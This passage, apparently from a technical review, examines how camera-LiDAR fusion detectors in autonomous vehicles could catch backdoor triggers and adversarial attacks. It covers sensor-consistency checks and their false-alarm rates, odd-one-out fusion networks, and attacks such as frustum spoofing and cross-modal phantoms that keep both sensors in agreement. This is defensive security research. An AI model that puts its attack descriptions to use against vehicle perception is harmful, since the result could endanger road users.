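These entries follow from what each detector receives in training, and no published experiment seems to have tested them. The last row also applies to a single physical object, such as a bag on a car's roof, if the attacker recorded it with both sensors for the training data.

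Resizing attacks, such as the one Chaturvedi and colleagues tested in MOBA, are harder to catch because every detector still reports the car. As with false labels, image outlines are little help in detecting a wrong length, so the vehicle also needs a second LiDAR detector that has not learned the backdoor.

### How often the check would raise a false alarm

The camera is usually the weaker sensor for 3D detection, and each real object that it misses counts as a disagreement. Suppose that there are 10 objects around the vehicle, that the LiDAR detector finds all of them, and that the camera detector misses 15% at any given moment. At 10 frames a second, the check records

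$$10\times 10\times 0.15=15$$

disagreements a second, with no trigger anywhere.

Step 4 of the check is there to filter these out. If the camera's misses were independent from frame to frame, it would miss a given object five times in a row with probability $0.15^5$, or about 0.00008. A new run of misses starts only after a frame in which the camera found the object, which has probability 0.85. The number of new alarms is therefore

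$$10\times10\times0.85\times0.15^5\approx 0.0065\ \text{per second},$$

or 23 an hour.

But a car that is half hidden behind a van in one frame is usually still half hidden a tenth of a second later. Suppose the camera misses 15% of objects overall, as before, but an object that it misses in one frame has a 90% chance of going undetected in the next. New runs of misses then start less often, with probability 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 per object and frame, but they last much longer:

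$$10\times10\times0.015\times0.9^4\approx 0.98\ \text{per second}$$

This is about 150 times the independent estimate. Waiting longer helps only slowly:

| Consecutive frames required | Waiting time | New alarms per hour, independent misses | New alarms per hour, persistent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 45,900 | 5,400 |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 23 | 3,500 |
| 10 | 1 s | 0.002 | 2,100 |
| 20 | 2 s | practically none | 730 |

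Waiting also delays any response, and at 50 km/h a vehicle travels 7 m in half a second. If an object is too far away for the camera detector, waiting will not remove the disagreement.

A developer could limit the check to objects the camera should detect, such as unobstructed cars nearby, which also matter most for a collision. Suppose three such cars are in view and the camera misses each one in 1% of frames, with half of the misses continuing into the next frame. Requiring a miss to last five frames before raising an alarm would then give about 34 false alarms an hour. If a vehicle met a real trigger once in 1,000 hours of driving, there would be about 34,000 false alarms for every genuine one. These rates are invented, but real triggers are presumably so rare that even a good check would produce mostly false alarms.

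The direction of the disagreement helps somewhat. In this example, all the false alarms come from objects that the LiDAR detects and the camera misses. When a LiDAR trigger hides a car, the camera detects the car and the LiDAR detector misses it. A check could therefore use a loose threshold for the first kind of disagreement and a strict one for the second. The second kind also occurs without a trigger, for example when the camera detector mistakes a picture of a car for a real one, but it may be much less frequent than the first.

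The loose threshold would be a problem for detecting a camera-only trigger, because the trigger produces the kind of disagreement that is already most common. Comparing the LiDAR detector with the fused detector would make more sense. A fused detector that relies mostly on LiDAR should normally keep a car that the camera misses, so its failure to report that car would be more informative.

Timing faults can also make the sensors disagree. Shahriar and colleagues showed that fused detectors perform poorly when one sensor's data arrives a frame late, and a late LiDAR scan would also affect the check. A car 4 m long that crosses the road at 54 km/h moves 1.5 m between frames. Seen from the side, its late LiDAR box and its current outline overlap by only 2.5/5.5, or about 0.45, so a check with a threshold of 0.5 would flag it in every frame. A late scan would affect all fast-crossing cars at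 once, whereas a trigger would normally affect only the car that carries it, so the number of flagged objects helps indicate the cause.

### Which sensor to believe

A disagreement between two sensors can't be settled by majority vote. If the camera detector reports a car and the LiDAR detector doesn't, either the LiDAR detector has missed a real car or the camera detector has reported one that isn't there. A third sensor such as radar could break the tie in many cases, although *Safety in Embodied AI* describes an attack in which one object misled camera, LiDAR and radar together.

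If the system trusts the LiDAR whenever the sensors disagree, a LiDAR-only trigger can still hide a car, because the system discards the camera's correct detection. The backdoor then works as though there were no check. On clean test data this rule would probably do well, since the LiDAR is more accurate on ordinary scenes and the rule would remove most false alarms with little loss of accuracy. A developer can create the same weakness without an explicit rule by tuning the alarm threshold on clean data until objects detected only by the camera rarely trigger an alarm.

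Relying on the camera when the sensors disagree is not a general solution either. It would expose the vehicle to camera-only triggers, and the camera estimates the distance to the car poorly.

The vehicle could instead respond in a way that is reasonable whichever sensor is wrong. It could keep a longer distance or slow down while the disagreement lasts, and brake harder only as the disputed object gets close. The response has to be mild enough to repeat for dozens of false alarms an hour. Braking sharply at each one would be dangerous, and anyone able to make the sensors disagree could use the check to stop the car.

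Research on LiDAR attacks has mostly focused on the perception software rather than on the controllers that act on its output. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) notes that most existing defences filter the point cloud or the detector's output, on the assumption that the filter will usually work. The study examines whether safety controllers can still keep a vehicle safe when such a defence fails. A controller faces much the same problem when a consistency check cannot identify which sensor is faulty.

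### Training the network to ignore a bad sensor

Another approach is to have the fused network compare its inputs and discount the one that doesn't fit the others. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is an early example with good results. Its driving experiment uses KITTI, but the model draws 2D boxes in the image rather than 3D ones. The model receives a photograph, a depth map made from the LiDAR points, and a second depth map computed from a pair of cameras.

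An "odd-one-out" network compares the features of the three inputs and outputs four probabilities, one for each input being corrupted and one for all of them being sound. The fusion layer contains four small networks. Three of them each leave out one input, and the fourth uses everything. The layer combines their outputs $e_i$ according to the probabilities $o_i$:

$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{4} o_i\,e_i$$

If the odd-one-out network assigns a 98% probability to the LiDAR map being corrupted, the result comes almost entirely from the small network that doesn't use LiDAR.

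To train this, Yang and colleagues corrupted one input at a time with small adversarial changes, computed with full knowledge of the defence. The table gives average precision for cars at medium difficulty:

| Fusion method | No attack | Photograph attacked | LiDAR depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features joined, ordinary training | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Simple fusion layer, trained on corrupted inputs | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
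| Learned weight for each input, trained on corrupted inputs | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out network | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Attacked input left out altogether | n/a | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

With ordinary training, two intact inputs gave almost no protection against a corrupted third. Protection required both training on corrupted inputs and a way for the network to exclude an input, since the training alone was not enough (second row).

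The method may have worked so well here because the network can ignore LiDAR when its prediction is uncertain, with almost no loss in score. In the last row, a model without the LiDAR map still scores 93.2, practically the same as with all three inputs. In 3D detection, ignoring LiDAR would reduce performance substantially, as the UniBEV comparison showed.

The method also needs at least three inputs, because a disagreement between two doesn't show which one is wrong. The third input in this experiment is a depth map that also comes from cameras. A sticker on a car would appear in both the photograph and the stereo pair, so both camera-based inputs could be wrong together and make the LiDAR look faulty.

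Yang and colleagues also tried comparing the outputs of separate single-input models, such as box coordinates and confidence scores, instead of their features. On KITTI, comparing outputs recognised a corrupted LiDAR map 94.4% of the time, against 98.2% for features, and correctly passed clean data 91.9% of the time, against 96.2%. Comparing features works better against adversarial changes, but it leaves the check more exposed to poisoned training.

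Yang and colleagues did not test their method on backdoors, and its training procedure may leave it vulnerable to them. The procedure presents each original training sample to the odd-one-out network as an example in which all three inputs are sound. In a poisoned dataset, some of those samples contain the trigger, so the network would learn to accept it and the fusion layer would learn to produce the attacker's boxes. A developer might avoid this by training only these two parts on a small set of trusted recordings. On KITTI, they make up about 3.3% of the model's parameters, and Yang and colleagues already keep the rest fixed.

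### Sensor dropout and reliability weights

Sensor dropout, the training method behind UniBEV's single-sensor scores, teaches a network to cope with a missing sensor. Both sensors are present during a backdoor attack, however, and dropout doesn't prepare the network for incorrect data from a sensor that is present. The network can still learn the trigger from poisoned samples in which neither sensor was dropped.

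Sensor dropout could still help with the runtime check. A network trained this way can process the same scene with both sensors, with LiDAR only and with cameras only, so it can supply the single-sensor detections that the check compares. A LiDAR-only trigger cannot affect the cameras-only run. Nobody seems to have tried this against a backdoor, and the cameras-only detections would be weak, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

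Reliability weighting, in which the network estimates how reliable each sensor is in the current scene, is a softer version of the same idea. The example in the third row of the table above kept roughly half of its clean score when one input was under attack. A backdoor would probably be harder to handle, because reliability estimates respond to signs of bad data, such as blur or darkness, and a sharp photograph of a car with a coloured sticker shows none of these. If the developer also trains the reliability weights on poisoned data, training rewards the network for relying more on whichever sensor's data contains the trigger.

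A study of camera–radar fusion supports comparing the sensors while driving, but it did not test backdoors. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied eight kinds of disturbance to camera images and three to radar data, one sensor at a time, and measured the effect on five fusion models. Disturbing the camera did severe damage even at moderate strength, while disturbing the radar did much less. They attribute this difference to the models' dependence on dense camera features, and to the filtering and confidence weighting that the models apply to sparse radar points. The models therefore have little protection when the camera fails. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating each sensor's reliability, checking the sensors against each other, and planning for the failure of either one.

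### Cleaning the input, and what nobody has tested

A vehicle could also clean each sensor's data before fusing it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (May 2026) describes a 2026 defence by El-Fatyany that does this for fused 3D detectors, so that an adversarial patch in one sensor's data cannot corrupt the combined features. A 2025 defence uses a generative model to find and remove adversarial points from suspicious parts of a LiDAR scan in real time.

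Some LiDAR defences check for violations of physics. According to the survey, Shadow-Catcher checks the shadows that objects cast in a point cloud, and LOP checks how point density relates to distance. These tests are suited to spoofed points, which may lack a shadow or have the wrong density. A physical trigger such as MOBA's reflective sign would probably pass both, because it is a real object that blocks the laser and returns the right number of points for its distance.

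Parsons and Li discuss cleaning the point cloud as a defence against their attack but do not test it. Their trigger is a dense cluster, which makes filters that remove outlying points an obvious choice. They object that distant pedestrians and cyclists return only a few points, so a strong filter would remove real people along with the trigger. Many of these filters also come from research on single objects with a few thousand points, whereas a driving scene has about 100,000. Backdoor defences from image classification are also a poor fit, since they are designed for models that output one label per input, and a detector outputs a varying number of boxes.

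According to the survey, a 2022 study of fused 3D detectors found that adversarial training against attacks on one sensor can make a detector more vulnerable to attacks on the other. A developer who worries mainly about LiDAR triggers would therefore have to repeat the camera tests after adding a defence against them.

The survey classes all of these as defences against adversarial attacks and concludes that no dedicated defence exists for backdoors in 3D perception. The four backdoor defences in its summary of perception research all protect image models. Zhang and colleagues tried a countermeasure on PIXOR, but it helped only a little. Khan and colleagues identify a similar gap for attacks on vehicle perception in general, where they find a lack of defences that take consistency between sensors into account. They blame a widespread belief that fusion is secure simply because it is redundant.

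A first test on a real backdoor could use the camera and LiDAR recordings that Chaturvedi and colleagues already have, with and without their sign, and would need no new hardware. Running a trusted camera detector and a trusted LiDAR detector on both sets would show how often the check flags the undersized boxes and how often it wrongly flags normal ones. If the recordings include continuous sequences, they would also show how long the camera's misses last, which had to be assumed in the false-alarm calculation above.

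### Attacks that keep the sensors in agreement

A consistency check can only detect errors that make the sensors disagree. Three attacks avoid causing such disagreement in different ways. None of them is a backdoor, since they all work on models the attacker did not train or poison.

Cao and colleagues 3D-printed objects they had computed to defeat both sensors, and recorded them with a real camera and LiDAR. When the attack succeeds, the object is missing from both the camera and LiDAR detections, so comparing them reveals no disagreement. A dual-modality trigger would have the same effect if each detector had learned its part of the trigger.

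*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents the frustum attack, which exploits the fact that cameras measure distance poorly. The attacker adds a few dozen false LiDAR points along the same line of sight as a real object. Because the camera image shows an object in that direction, it seems to confirm the false points. The attack succeeded against three LiDAR-only detectors and five fusion models that combined the sensors at different stages. The attacker did not need to know how any of them worked.

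The same weakness limits any check that matches outlines in the image. If a car seen from behind is 20 m away, and a box of the right size with the same centre in the image is placed at 28 m, the box's outline is 20/28 as wide and as high as it should be, which gives an overlap of 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the check would accept the box anywhere between about 14 and 28 m, so it would miss a backdoor that shifted boxes within that range. The false labels in BadFusion moved cars to half or double their distance, where the overlap is 0.25, so the check would detect a model that reproduced those labels exactly.

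In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated an attacker who makes a nonexistent object appear in the data from both sensors at once. They pasted a car or a pedestrian into KITTI images and added a matching cluster of points at the corresponding place in the LiDAR scan. The detector reported the phantom with a confidence above 0.5 in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%). The attack succeeded slightly more often with cars (88%) than with pedestrians (83%).

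This is weaker evidence about fusion than it appears. Khan and Hasan describe a system that attaches image features to the LiDAR points, but the detector they name is PointPillars, which in its standard form takes only the point cloud. They also report no run with the false points and an unaltered image, so the points alone might have produced most of the 342 detections. If so, the agreement between the sensors made no difference to those detections. The simulation also leaves out the physical difficulty of spoofing both sensors at once. Even so, a check that compares the two sensors would probably not flag a phantom that appears in both.

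A dual-modality backdoor needs less equipment on the road than sensor spoofing, but training one of the two detectors on trusted data would expose the backdoor. This would not help against the objects Cao and colleagues designed, because they also fool detectors trained on clean data.
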